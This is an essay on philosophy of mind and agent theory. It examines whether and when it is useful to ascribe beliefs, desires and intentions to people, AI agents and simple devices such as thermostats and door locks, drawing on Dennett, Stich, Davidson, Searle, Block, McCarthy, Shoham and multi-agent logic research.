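Dennett's intentional stance starts by assuming that an agent is perfectly rational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), objects that this misdescribes the people whose actions we explain every day. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich supposes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. An astronaut might likewise send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. A perfectly rational agent would make neither mistake, so if only perfectly rational agents had beliefs, these explanations would make no sense, and neither would psychologists' research on errors in reasoning.

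Stich proposes that we measure other people against ourselves instead of against an ideal. He illustrates this with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data implied that the operation was dangerous, but only through a theorem that a mathematician proved six months later, and nobody blames him for missing the danger. Otto has memorised an instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees the light and remembers the instruction, but does nothing. He says that evacuating never occurred to him. People would look for a hidden motive, because they can't imagine making Otto's mistake themselves.

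Stich finds two answers in Dennett's earlier work. On the "hard line", when someone is irrational, his beliefs cannot be coherently described, and an observer has to explain the lapse from the design or physical stance. Stich replies that we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. He also rejects the idea that evolution makes animals nearly rational. An animal that avoids every food similar to one that once made it ill will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, and may survive better because of them.

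On the "soft line", an observer starts from the ideal and adds limits on memory and reasoning until the description fits. Stich thinks this is much better, but Dennett had misgivings and compared a theory of belief that permits some level of error to a rule of chess that allows up to *k* illegal moves in a legal game.

In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett replied that by "rational" he did not mean perfectly consistent, or believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. He also noted that we expect much of the lemonade seller's behaviour to be rational despite his mistake. If a customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised, apologise and hand over the two cents. We expect surprise because we think he believed the change was right, and an apology because we think he didn't want to cheat.

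This is a good answer to the charge that the intentional stance has no place for people who make mistakes, but it doesn't explain the mistake itself. To explain why the boy was two cents short, an observer needs to know how he subtracts and where he went wrong, and can't learn this from his beliefs about money or his wish to be honest. Dennett writes in *True Believers* that the predictor only needs a system to be rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter to its situation at the time. That is enough to predict most actions, but explaining lapses requires an account of the process that produced them.

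### The reason someone acted on

When Davidson published his paper in 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons couldn't be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On these philosophers' view, the sentence doesn't cite Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. They thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it in a way that makes its point clear. For example, we understand why a motorist raises his arm when we learn that he is signalling a turn.

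Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but argued that redescription is not enough to explain them, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a man visits his aunt in hospital. He is fond of her, and he also knows that she is rewriting her will. Either motive, with suitable beliefs and the rationality premise, entails that he visits her. If he went only for the money, "he went because he is fond of her" is false, even though he is fond of her. Davidson held that the reason the man acted on is the one that caused him to go, and saw no other good account of "because".

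Hempel's model doesn't capture this difference. He discusses a copper rod that gets longer when someone heats and stretches it at the same time. Hempel says that a derivation from a law about heat or one from a law about stress explains why the rod got longer, though explaining *how much* longer requires both. This is reasonable for the rod, because heat and stress both acted on it, but the nephew's affection may have had no effect.

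An observer can sometimes find out which motive someone acted on by removing one. If the nephew learns that the will is already final and stays at home, he was probably going for the money. But if either motive alone would have been enough, he will go anyway, and the test doesn't show which one he acted on.

Being a cause isn't sufficient either, as Davidson later showed with the case of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to rid himself of the weight and danger, and believes he could do so by loosening his grip. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hands loosen. The belief and desire caused him to let go, and would have been reasons for letting go, but he didn't do it intentionally. The attitudes have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could specify what that way is.

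### As-if intentionality

If reasons explain actions by causing them, it matters whether the agent really has the attitudes an observer ascribes to it. John Searle distinguished real intentionality, the property of being about something, from "as-if" intentionality. A person who hasn't drunk all day is thirsty. Someone may also call a lawn thirsty after a week without rain, but the lawn has no desire for water and only behaves in some ways as if it did. Searle argued that without this distinction everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom.

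The gardener's remark can still support predictions, such as that the lawn will recover if she waters it. But on Searle's view, it can't explain the recovery by citing a desire, because the lawn has no desire that could cause it.

Ned Block makes a similar point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* about a machine whose behaviour is as good as a person's. He defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. He imagines a machine that holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. Its makers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the reply recorded there. After each later remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and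 types the next line.

Nobody could build this machine. If the judge chose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn and took 30 turns, the list would have to cover 10⁹⁰ sequences of remarks, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. The machine answers as an intelligent person would, but it only looks up its replies, and Block concludes that any intelligence they show belongs to the people who wrote the list.

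Suppose the machine says it is going to rain. An observer who ascribes that belief to it can correctly derive that it will advise a friend to take an umbrella and to bring in the washing. A person could give both pieces of advice because of one belief, but the machine produces them from separate entries, and deleting one entry would not change the other. No typed question reveals this difference, because the makers chose every entry so that the answers would be consistent with each other.

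*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block stipulates that the machine gives the answers an intelligent person would, so the difference would have to lie elsewhere, such as in how its talk relates to its other behaviour. Block's defenders could then imagine a larger table that also controls a robot's movements.

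### Patterns and higher-level explanations

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a milder realism about beliefs. He argues that they are real because they belong to a pattern in behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. He compares several pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots, that were produced by adding different amounts of random noise to the same simple arrangement of stripes. He counts a pattern as real if there is a shorter way to describe the picture than listing every dot.

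Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits, at one bit each. If noise has reversed 1 per cent of the dots, someone can describe the stripes and then give the positions of the nine wrong dots at about ten bits each, which takes little more than 90 bits in total. With a quarter of the dots reversed, the most efficient code still takes about 730 bits. With half reversed, no code is shorter than the full list, so there is no longer a pattern. Likewise, a description of a system's beliefs and goals can get many details wrong and still pick out something real, if it lets an observer predict behaviour from far less information than a full account would require.

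Bennett, who calls himself Dennett's ally, wants a stricter condition. He points out that an animal may get food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and that these episodes may share no chemical feature that sets them apart from its other behaviour. They are alike in that the animal does something likely to bring it food. Bennett thinks an explanation in terms of wanting food is legitimate only when it unifies episodes like these. If an animal just waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, a description of the stimulus and the response already covers all the facts.

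This explains why a mental description can be worth having even when every movement has a chemical explanation. It doesn't answer Block, because the table machine's replies are as varied as a person's and have the same unity. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism, and proposes asking instead how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If a system realizes the pattern well, a short program can compute the interpretation. This makes the system's physical states relevant again, but the answer depends a good deal on which states the program has to interpret.

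Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave another account of higher-level explanation in *Program Explanation* (1990). Suppose a sealed flask cracks when the water in it boils. One molecule broke the first bond in the glass, but if it had missed, another would have done the same. The temperature of the water ensured that some molecule would strike hard enough, though it didn't strike the glass itself. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" for the cracking. We learn from the temperature that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed, which an explanation citing only the molecule leaves out.

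A driver's belief that a man is about to step into the road could explain her braking in this way. Many slightly different patterns of activity in her brain would have amounted to the same belief, and any of them would have made her brake. The belief itself need not produce the braking, as long as having it ensures that some state that does is present. Jackson and Pettit therefore require less than Davidson, who holds that the reason is itself a cause, but more than a pattern that happens to fit her behavior.

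The table machine is a harder case. Whenever an observer would ascribe the belief about rain to it, the conversation leads to suitable advice, so the belief seems to program for the advice. But this is only because the makers checked each entry, and it is at least as natural to explain what the machine types by the makers' beliefs about rain.

### What prediction leaves open

People who hold that attitudes must be causes have to accept that successful predictions can't show that attitudes cause anything. Stich holds that beliefs are inner states that help to cause behaviour. On his view, if the brain turned out to lack the organisation that everyday psychology assumes, there would be no beliefs. A passenger's predictions that the driver will brake would still be right as often as before, but the explanation "she braked because she saw him" would be false.

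Even those who think a pattern is enough have to accept that predictability doesn't settle every case. Dennett claimed that almost no discovery about the brain could show that people lack beliefs, but he made an exception for "people" who turned out to be puppets under remote control from Mars. Stich points out that the puppets would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else. If their movements don't come from beliefs of their own, then having beliefs takes more than such predictability, and those who think a pattern is enough have to say what else is required.

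The difference can matter in practice when someone has to correct a mistake. If a person wrongly believes that the post office closes at five, a friend can correct her once, and she will plan differently from then on. If the makers of Block's machine had the same false belief, it would affect every stored conversation in which the closing time comes up, and someone would have to find and change each of those entries separately.

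## The claimed advantages of mental descriptions

Ben-Naïm and colleagues say AI researchers use cognitive agents so much because there is a large philosophical literature on beliefs, goals and intentions, the mathematics is well understood, and the descriptions are highly abstract and have strong explanatory power. McCarthy wrote that describing a machine in mental terms is most useful when people know little about its structure. Others recommend such descriptions because people find them easy to understand, having described one another this way all their lives.

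Explanatory power depends on whether the ascribed attitudes cause the action, or at least belong to a real pattern in it. The other five advantages don't depend on this, because a description can help someone design or predict a system without explaining what it does.

### The philosophical literature

Designers can draw on the philosophical literature instead of working out for themselves how an intention differs from a desire. Cohen and Levesque's logic owes much to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention. Agent researchers also adopted J. L. Austin and John Searle's theory of speech acts, in which saying something is a kind of action. This made it easier to treat messages and physical actions in a single theory, so that a program can plan to ask a question the same way it plans to open a door.

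However, the literature is large partly because philosophers disagree, and a designer has to choose between their views. It also covers many more attitudes than the usual logics do. *Reasoning with Artificial Mental States* (Ehab and Ismail, 2020) illustrates this range with the example of Ted, who has promised to go hunting with a friend at the weekend. He also has an overdue report to write, and he fears that his boss will fire him if he doesn't work on it. He believes he could do both if there were an internet connection where they are going, but he doubts there is one, so he fears that he won't finish the report. Because he is paranoid, he believes what he fears.

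Ehab and Ismail argue that BDI logics, even with obligations added, cannot straightforwardly represent someone who forms an intention to avoid what he fears. Their own logic allows any number of attitudes and connects them by "bridge rules", such as one that leads Ted, their example, from fearing something to believing it. But someone has to write these rules. There are six ordered pairs of attitudes to consider with belief, desire and intention, and 42 with Ted's promises, beliefs, obligations, intentions, fears, regrets and doubts. A rule that holds for Ted also may not hold for anyone else.

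### What the mathematics guarantees

Logicians can prove results about knowledge that are far from obvious. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) consider systems with several components, each with its own state. They say a component knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the whole system in which that component's state is the same as it is now. This notion of knowledge satisfies the axioms of S5, a standard logic in which whatever an agent knows is true.

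S5 is not always the whole story, however. Suppose two robots, Alice and Bob, observe their surroundings and then exchange honest messages, and never forget anything. Alice doesn't know whether it is raining in San Francisco. But she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it isn't raining and Bob doesn't know that it isn't. S5 allows Alice to be in this state, but Fagin and colleagues show that she can't be:

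1. If it weren't raining, Bob could truthfully tell Alice, "I don't know that it's raining."
2. Alice would conclude that it wasn't raining.
3. The two robots would then have learned something about the weather just by talking, although neither had any information about it beforehand. This is impossible, so it must be raining.
4. Alice can go through the same argument, so she knows that it is raining. But we assumed that she didn't.

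The result is different if "it is raining" is replaced with "the line between us is working". Alice sends Bob the message "Hello", and he receives it. He now knows that the line is working, but she doesn't know whether her message arrived. She does know that either the line is working and Bob knows it, or it is down and he has no way to tell. This state of knowledge was impossible in the rain example, but the argument that ruled it out fails here at its first step, because Bob couldn't send Alice anything if the line were down.

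The mathematics therefore shows exactly what follows from a set of assumptions, but the designer has to find out which assumptions her system meets. Here she needs to know whether the robots forget and whether the facts they talk about can affect their communication.

A designer can also write instructions that refer to what a system knows. Suppose a robot starts at place 0 on a track. At each step it either stays where it is or moves one place to the right, and its sensor gives its position with an error of at most one. Its only instruction is to halt as soon as it knows that it is at place 2, 3 or 4. The robot can't run this program as written, because it doesn't specify how to test for knowledge. One solution is to halt when the sensor reads 3 or more. A reading of 3 means that the robot is at 2, 3 or 4. Higher readings are also consistent with places beyond 4, but a robot that follows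 this rule never gets that far, because the sensor always reads at least 3 at place 4.

The robot's knowledge and the right program for it therefore depend on each other. They must be worked out together, which can take a great deal of computation in larger systems. Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, cite this difficulty as the reason for a variant of such programs. They look for an implementation by solving a sequence of model-checking problems, in which a computer checks whether a model of a system satisfies a formula.

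### Agent programming languages

Programmers who want to use beliefs and goals directly can write in an agent programming language. But Ben-Naïm and colleagues point out that these languages lack some of the logic's operators, including a complete set for combining sentences with "and", "or" and "not". A proof about an agent in the logic therefore doesn't apply to a program written in Jason or 2APL unless someone also shows that the program behaves as the logic requires. *An Agent Programming Manifesto* (Logan, 2016) reports that Michael Winikoff identified the lack of techniques for giving such assurance about multi-agent systems as one barrier to their adoption.

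Logan himself judged that agent programming had had "minimal" impact on mainstream AI and on applications. He cites a 2008 survey of 25 projects, most of them academic, in which at most 24 per cent used a BDI language and 40 per cent used no agent language. A survey published in 2014 identified 46 mature applications of agent technology, of which only 10 per cent clearly used a BDI platform. The true share may have been higher, because information was missing for some applications. These figures are more than a decade old.

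Researchers disagreed about how to respond to the low uptake. Winikoff looked at applications presented at the field's main conference in 2010 and 2012 and found that most didn't need agents that reason about goals. He recommended that researchers stop designing agent languages and work on how agents interact. Logan replied that this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since developers might be avoiding intelligent agents because the existing languages support them so poorly. He also rejected the more hopeful view that new kinds of language always take time to catch on, as object-oriented languages did. He pointed out that developers were already using other languages to build the applications that ought to need agent languages, such as simple autonomous vehicles.

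The low uptake is stronger evidence against the languages than against mental descriptions, because an engineer can decide what a vehicle should believe and want in each situation and then write the program in any language.

### One specification, two mechanisms

Ben-Naïm and colleagues call this freedom abstraction. A mental description leaves open how the machine works, so very different mechanisms can fit the same description. The page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling – situated automata* (1994), part of a survey of agent designs, quotes an example from Leslie Kaelbling. A designer wants a machine with an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. She knows that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. Suppose the machine has one sensor that is on exactly when it is raining and another that is on exactly when the sun is out.

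The machine could be a program that stores sentences. When the rain sensor comes on, the program adds "it is raining" to its list of beliefs, uses a rule to derive "the ground is wet", and adds that too. It deletes "the ground is wet" if the sun comes out when it isn't raining. The output bit is on whenever "the ground is wet" is in the list.

The other way is to use a small circuit with one bit of memory and no sentences at all:

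new bit = rain or (old bit and not sun)

| Weather | Rain sensor | Sun sensor | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shower | on | off | on |
| The rain stops, but it stays cloudy | off | off | on |
| The sun comes out | off | on | off |
| The clouds return | off | off | off |

The sensor readings are the same in the second and fourth rows, but the outputs differ because the circuit has kept some information about the past. Someone who saw only the sensors and the output could not tell which of the two machines was inside.

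The circuit is a *situated automaton*. Stanley Rosenschein and Kaelbling developed a theory of such machines in the 1980s, together with software that turns a designer's statements about the world into circuits. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990) define information much as Fagin and colleagues define knowledge. Part of a machine carries the information that *p* if *p* is true in every possible state of the world in which that part has its present value. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986), Rosenschein and Kaelbling point out that knowledge in this sense can satisfy the axioms of S5 even if the machine doesn't store any formulas. The designer's software does all the reasoning with sentences while it builds the circuit. The finished circuit can then respond within a time limit that the designer can prove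 in advance, which is useful in a robot that has to avoid obstacles.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein also define goals in terms of information. The designer fixes one ultimate goal, which they call Nirvana, and part of a machine has the goal *p* if it carries the information that *p* implies Nirvana. Suppose an agent is hungry, and there is a sandwich in the right-hand drawer and an apple in the left. Opening either drawer would get it food, so opening each one is a goal. The same inference failed for the seller who had three ways to deliver his parcel, but it is valid here because a "goal" is anything sufficient for Nirvana, whether or not the agent intends to do it. The agent commits itself to the right-hand drawer by losing the information that the left-hand one would also work.

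Dynamic goals are more worth ascribing to a machine than static ones. A dynamic goal changes while the machine is running, as when a delivery robot receives a new address, and describing the robot's actions in terms of its current goal can greatly simplify its design. A static goal is a condition that the machine's behaviour is designed to make true. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call ascribing static goals "somewhat superfluous" because such a goal is just a specification, though ascribing it may help the designer organise her thoughts.

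This kind of abstraction has drawbacks. If the designer learns that a sprinkler also wets the ground at six every morning, she can add a sentence to the first program, but she has to build a new circuit. An observer also can't use the definition of information to say that the circuit *wrongly* believes that the ground is wet, although mistakes are often what people most want to describe. If a fault could turn the rain sensor on in dry weather, the output bit would no longer carry the information that the ground is wet, even when it was pouring.

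It is also debatable whether such machines lack beliefs or lack only sentences. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon reply to a broader movement that denied that intelligent systems work with symbols. They argue that the systems usually cited to support this denial are "thoroughly symbolic (and representational)". One could similarly call the circuit's output bit a symbol for wet ground, in which case the two machines would differ only in how they represent the world.

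### Messages between agents

A mental description is hard for an outsider to check because it leaves out the mechanism. This matters little to the designer of a single agent, who decides which beliefs and goals it should have, but much more when agents with different owners exchange messages.

In the 1990s, work on the logic of rational agents influenced an international standard for messages between agents, called FIPA after the organisation that published it. Ben-Naïm and colleagues report that researchers criticised the standard for assuming that agents are sincere. An agent that followed it would believe everything another agent told it. One response was to separate what the speaker means from what the hearer comes to believe, which depends on how honest and competent the hearer thinks the speaker is.

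Requiring agents to say only what they believe protects the hearer, but it doesn't make the standard enforceable. Suppose a seller's program tells a buyer's program that it has posted her parcel, and the parcel never arrives. The seller's program may have lied, or it may have believed a faulty scanner. The buyer can't inspect the program to find out which, so she can't show that it broke the rule. Mental concepts can therefore be a poor basis for a public standard even when they are a good basis for designing an agent.

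Munindar Singh and Marco Colombetti worked on an alternative based on *social commitments*, in which an agent that publicly asserts something commits itself to the truth of that assertion. The agent can't later deny having made the assertion and mustn't act in ways that conflict with it. The buyer can then hold the seller to what his program said, whatever the program believed. But Ben-Naïm and colleagues note that this approach usually requires assumptions too, such as that messages are public and that recipients interpret them correctly. They also doubt that commitments are entirely independent of the mental states of the agents who make them.

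### Systems whose workings are unknown

An observer who can't see inside a system often has no better way to predict it than to ascribe beliefs and goals to it. In one of Dennett's examples, the US secretary of state announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. This has never happened, yet anyone can predict much of what would follow. The president would confer with his cabinet, the secretary would lose his duties during an investigation, newspapers would print editorials, and readers would write letters about them. No practical extension of physics or biology could predict these events.

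This may suggest that mental descriptions are only a substitute for better information. Perhaps a clever enough observer wouldn't need to ascribe beliefs to people, just as an engineer doesn't need to ascribe them to a thermostat.

Dennett answers this by imagining Martians who predict human behaviour entirely by physics. A Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner telephones her husband and asks him to pick up some wine. Both get it right, but the Martian has to work out a vast number of other things, including that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. He is amazed that the human could get the same answer without these calculations, and wonders how she knew that the man who got out of the car to buy the wine would get back in.

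She knew because he wanted to get home. If the traffic had been different or the nearest shop had been closed, he would probably have taken another route or gone to another shop, and the car would still have arrived with a bottle in it. The Martian can calculate what would happen in each case, but unless he thinks of Mr Gardner as wanting to bring home wine, he won't see why they all end the same way. Dennett's claim is stronger than McCarthy's because it implies that a mental description can be worth having even when the observer knows everything about the mechanism.

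Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who enters a contest with a human already treats her as having beliefs about the result and a desire to win. The Martians must therefore have the concepts of belief and desire, because they apply them to themselves and each other. At most, they could fail to notice that the concepts also apply to us.

The story doesn't show that the Martian predicts less accurately. He predicts correctly, and would have done so even if Mr Gardner had fainted at the wheel, which the human couldn't have foreseen from the telephone call. Mental descriptions work only while the system behaves more or less rationally. Dennett compares the exceptions to a partly melted amplifier, for which nobody can draw a normal wiring diagram. When someone seems to be deceiving himself, for example, there may be no clear answer about what he believes. An observer who ascribed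 beliefs because she didn't know the mechanism will then struggle to find out what went wrong.

### Ease of understanding

People are used to explaining each other's actions by beliefs and goals, so descriptions of machines in the same terms should be easy to follow. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez asks whether people really ascribe mental states to robots and other AI systems, and whether doing so makes them trust the systems more. He finds too little evidence to answer either question. He does accept that ascribing mental states makes interaction easier. For example, someone playing a computer game will enjoy it more if she thinks her opponent has evil intentions.

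Many studies ask participants what a robot believed or wanted, and the question may prompt them to think of an answer. Brain imaging doesn't rely on what participants say, but researchers still have to assume that participants do the task by ascribing mental states and not by some other kind of reasoning. The imaging results also conflict. One 2008 study found that more humanlike machines produced more activity in the brain regions that people use to infer intentions. Another 2008 study found that artificial agents didn't activate regions associated with this ability, however human they looked. In a 2012 experiment with the game rock-paper-scissors, people's brains responded differently depending on whether they thought they were playing a person or a machine.

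Páez cites a 2011 meta-analysis of research on trust in human-robot interaction. The robot's characteristics, especially how well it performed, had the largest influence on whether people trusted it. People's attitudes to robots had only a small influence, though few studies had examined them. None of these results directly measures understanding. Researchers could measure it by comparing how well two groups predict a machine's next action, one that knows its beliefs and goals and one that knows its rules.

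Páez worries mainly that making a machine easier to read can make it harder to find out how it really decides. Some systems, for example, translate their internal states into reasons in ordinary language. A patient with a companion robot may only need to feel that it is sympathetic, and learning how it works might make it less helpful to her. But her doctors need to know how it chooses what to tell her. Páez suggests that how much opacity people should tolerate depends on how much trust the robot's use requires.

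This is less of a problem for a program that stores its goals and consults them when it acts. If such a cleaning robot reports that it turned back because it wanted to recharge, the report can describe an actual step in its computation, and an engineer who thinks it turned back too early can change the goal. A robot that learned its behaviour from examples could give the same reason without storing such a goal, in which case the engineer would find no goal setting to change.

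## Locks, light switches, thermostats and cars

Ben-Naïm and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that mental descriptions fit almost anything, even functional objects. We can see what such a description adds by treating the lock on Anna's front door as an agent and deriving its behaviour in the same way as the seller's.

Suppose the lock has one goal, which is to admit the key holder and nobody else. Anna puts her key in.

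1. The lock believes that someone has inserted the matching key.
2. It believes that whoever inserts the matching key is the key holder.
3. It therefore believes that the key holder is at the door.
4. It wants to admit the key holder, and believes that the only way to do so is to release the bolt.
5. It therefore intends to release the bolt.
6. It is able to release the bolt.
7. An agent does what it intends and is able to do, so the lock releases the bolt.

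Line 3 uses the axiom that agents believe whatever their beliefs imply. Line 5 moves from a goal to an intention. That step failed for the seller because he had other goals and three ways to deliver his parcel, but it works for the lock, which has only one goal and one way to achieve it. If someone inserts the wrong key, the lock doesn't form the belief in line 3, and the door stays shut.

A locksmith would explain the same events by the lock's mechanism. In a common type of lock, the key goes into a metal cylinder called the plug, which has to turn to draw back the bolt. Several small pins, each in two pieces, stick into the plug and stop it turning. The matching key lifts every pin until the gap between its two pieces is level with the edge of the plug, so the plug can turn.

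| Mental statement | Mechanical equivalent |
|---|---|
| The lock wants to admit only the key holder | The maker cut the pins to fit her key |
| It believes that the key holder is at the door | The gap in every pin is level with the edge of the plug |
| It intends to release the bolt | The plug is free to turn |
| It is able to release the bolt | Nothing is blocking the bolt |
| It releases the bolt | The plug turns and draws back the bolt |

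The statements in the two descriptions match one for one, so both predict that the door will open for the same keys. The mental description also distinguishes belief from intention, which the lock's behavior doesn't require. A porter who believes that Anna is at the door may still decide not to open it, but the lock's plug is free to turn once the pins are level, so the lock can't have the belief without the intention.

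The mental description also suggests some false predictions. If Anna loses her key and knocks, an agent that wanted to let her in would open the door, but the lock stays shut. An observer can save the description by adding that the lock can't hear knocking, can't recognise her face and knows nothing about her except the shape of her key. But each correction removes something we would expect of an agent with this goal, until we are left with only the rule that the matching key opens the door.

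Dennett nevertheless writes in *Kinds of Minds* that a lock and key "exhibit the crudest form of intentionality", or aboutness, as do receptors in brain cells that accept particular molecules (quoted in Vallicella, *Intentionality in Lock and Keys*). Even if he is right, that doesn't make the mental description any better at predicting what the lock will do.

### Coherent descriptions that add nothing

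Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will, and does so exactly when it believes that we want it to. We flick the switch to tell it what we want. Shoham calls this description perfectly coherent, but adds that "it does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply. He does not object to such language in general, since the paper proposes programming computers in terms of beliefs, commitments and capabilities.

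Before anyone ascribes a mental quality to part of a machine, Shoham asks for a precise theory of that quality which roughly matches its everyday meaning. He also wants a demonstration that the part obeys the theory, and that the theory helps people analyse or design the machine. The light switch fails because a theory of its beliefs doesn't help with either task. Shoham's example of a useful theory is the logic of knowledge for networks of processors, which lets engineers say that one processor doesn't yet know that the network is back up. They could replace "know" with a statement about the possible states of all the processors, but such statements would get complicated and hard to follow. With the light switch, the replacement is shorter than the original, because "it believes that we want current" becomes "it is on".

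Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, point out that if an agent is anything that acts rationally and without outside intervention, then even a transistor, essentially an electronic switch, is an agent. They add that most adults would find Shoham's description of the light switch absurd, and perhaps infantile, because the more people know about a system, the less they need beliefs and wants to explain it.

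This can't be the whole explanation, because what matters is whether the observer has a simpler description that predicts as much. A child who has no idea what is behind the light switch can predict it perfectly from the rule that down is on. Wooldridge and Jennings give the opposite example of someone who has a complete technical description of a computer but would hardly use it to explain why a menu appears when she clicks on an icon. Their definition of an agent reflects this by requiring that the system's simplest consistent description be a mental one.

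Dennett discusses an even less promising candidate, the lectern in the room where he was speaking. He supposes that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all else to stay there. A rational agent with these attitudes would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett rejects the description because it does not improve our predictions. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he had chosen its attitudes to fit. The ascription also fails McCarthy's requirement that it distinguish a machine's present state from other states the machine could be in. "It believes that we want current" distinguishes a switch that is on from one that is off, but the lectern would have the same belief whatever happened to it.

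### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy chose the thermostat as an example knowing that nobody needs the concept of belief to understand one. His thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase is part of our language, not of the thermostat.

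He then compares this ascription with his criteria for a good one. An agent's beliefs should be as consistent as possible, should come from observation or from other beliefs, and should lead to actions that serve its goals. An observer should also ascribe only the beliefs needed to explain the behaviour, which for a stone means none. The thermostat does well by these criteria, but partly because they are easy for such a simple device to meet. For example, it can't make mistakes in reasoning because it doesn't reason.

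McCarthy admits that the benefit of ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is modest. He does claim that the same beliefs fit all possible thermostats, however they measure temperature. But if the set temperature is 20 degrees, the rule "on below 19, off above 21" also fits them all, and it doesn't mention beliefs.

Searle found McCarthy's thermostat example ridiculous. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Science* in which he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three, and Searle says he admires McCarthy's courage. On Searle's view, a thermostat has at most as-if intentionality, the kind we attribute to a lawn when we call it thirsty. But his ridicule doesn't identify a criterion for belief that the thermostat fails, and McCarthy wasn't claiming that it has a mental life like ours.

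McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, defends the thermostat example by comparing it to the number one. If we only thought about sets with one member, we wouldn't bother with the concept of number. But we also think about larger sets, and the number system works best if it includes one and even zero. McCarthy thinks a theory of mental qualities should similarly include the thermostat as a limiting case, with a stone corresponding to zero.

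Simple cases help people define belief. For example, McCarthy asks whether a thermostat should have a single belief that the room is too cold, or one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He prefers to ascribe a belief about the actual temperature if the thermometer might be faulty, because an observer can then say that this belief is false. However, the comparison with arithmetic has a weakness. The number one belongs with the other numbers because we can add it to them, but a thermostat's beliefs don't combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. Beliefs are worth ascribing to people and complex programs in large part because they do combine in this way.

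McCarthy also mentions the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the whole room is hot and make the bed too cold. He notes that most people don't need the word "think" to understand this, but that it probably helps some users. The word can remind them that the control may be warmer than the room, though "the control measures the temperature only where it is" would do that too.

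### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett requires a mental explanation to unite otherwise disparate episodes. He calls this the unity condition and uses it to exclude thermostats. An observer could say that a thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. There is also a physical explanation, which uses more general principles and can be more exact. Bennett thinks that not knowing the physical explanation is not enough to justify preferring the mental one.

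An animal that gets food in many different ways meets the condition, because the situations it acts in may have nothing in common except that it can do something in them that will get it food. Since animals make mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that resemble, to the animal's senses, ones in which it could get food, so an animal that snaps at a scrap of bark can still be trying to eat a fly.

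A thermostat's behaviour has no such variety. It always turns on the heating by closing the same switch when the temperature at its sensor falls below a certain level, so the rule "When the temperature falls below 65, the switch closes" covers every case. The lock fails the unity condition for the same reason.

The condition also helps an observer decide what a system wants. In Bennett's example, a monkey's cry makes its companions climb trees. The monkey may want them to believe a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb. If it also cries when the others could use the information in some other way, that is evidence that it wants them to have the belief. Similarly, there would be evidence that the lock wants to admit Anna, and not merely to open for a certain shape of metal, if it sometimes let her in without her key or refused a thief who had it, but it does neither.

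Bennett says the unity condition is a matter of degree and does not depend on whether something is an animal or an artefact. A machine whose behaviour is varied enough could therefore satisfy it.

### A lock and a porter

Suppose Anna's building also has a porter who, like the lock, is there to admit her and turn strangers away. The porter can give up this goal, for instance by resigning, but the lock's goal depends on its maker and owner. The lock "wants" to keep strangers out when it is on Anna's front door, but an identical lock on a cell door "wants" to keep a prisoner in. Dennett similarly notes that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment.

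According to Bennett, Dennett thinks a machine has particular desires only because of what its owners want it for, and animals have desires only because of what evolution selected their features for. Bennett objects that people explained behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. He thinks an animal's behaviour in actual and possible environments is enough to justify ascribing desires to it. A lock's behaviour is not enough, because it is the same whether the lock is keeping people in or out, so an observer has to ask what its owner wants.

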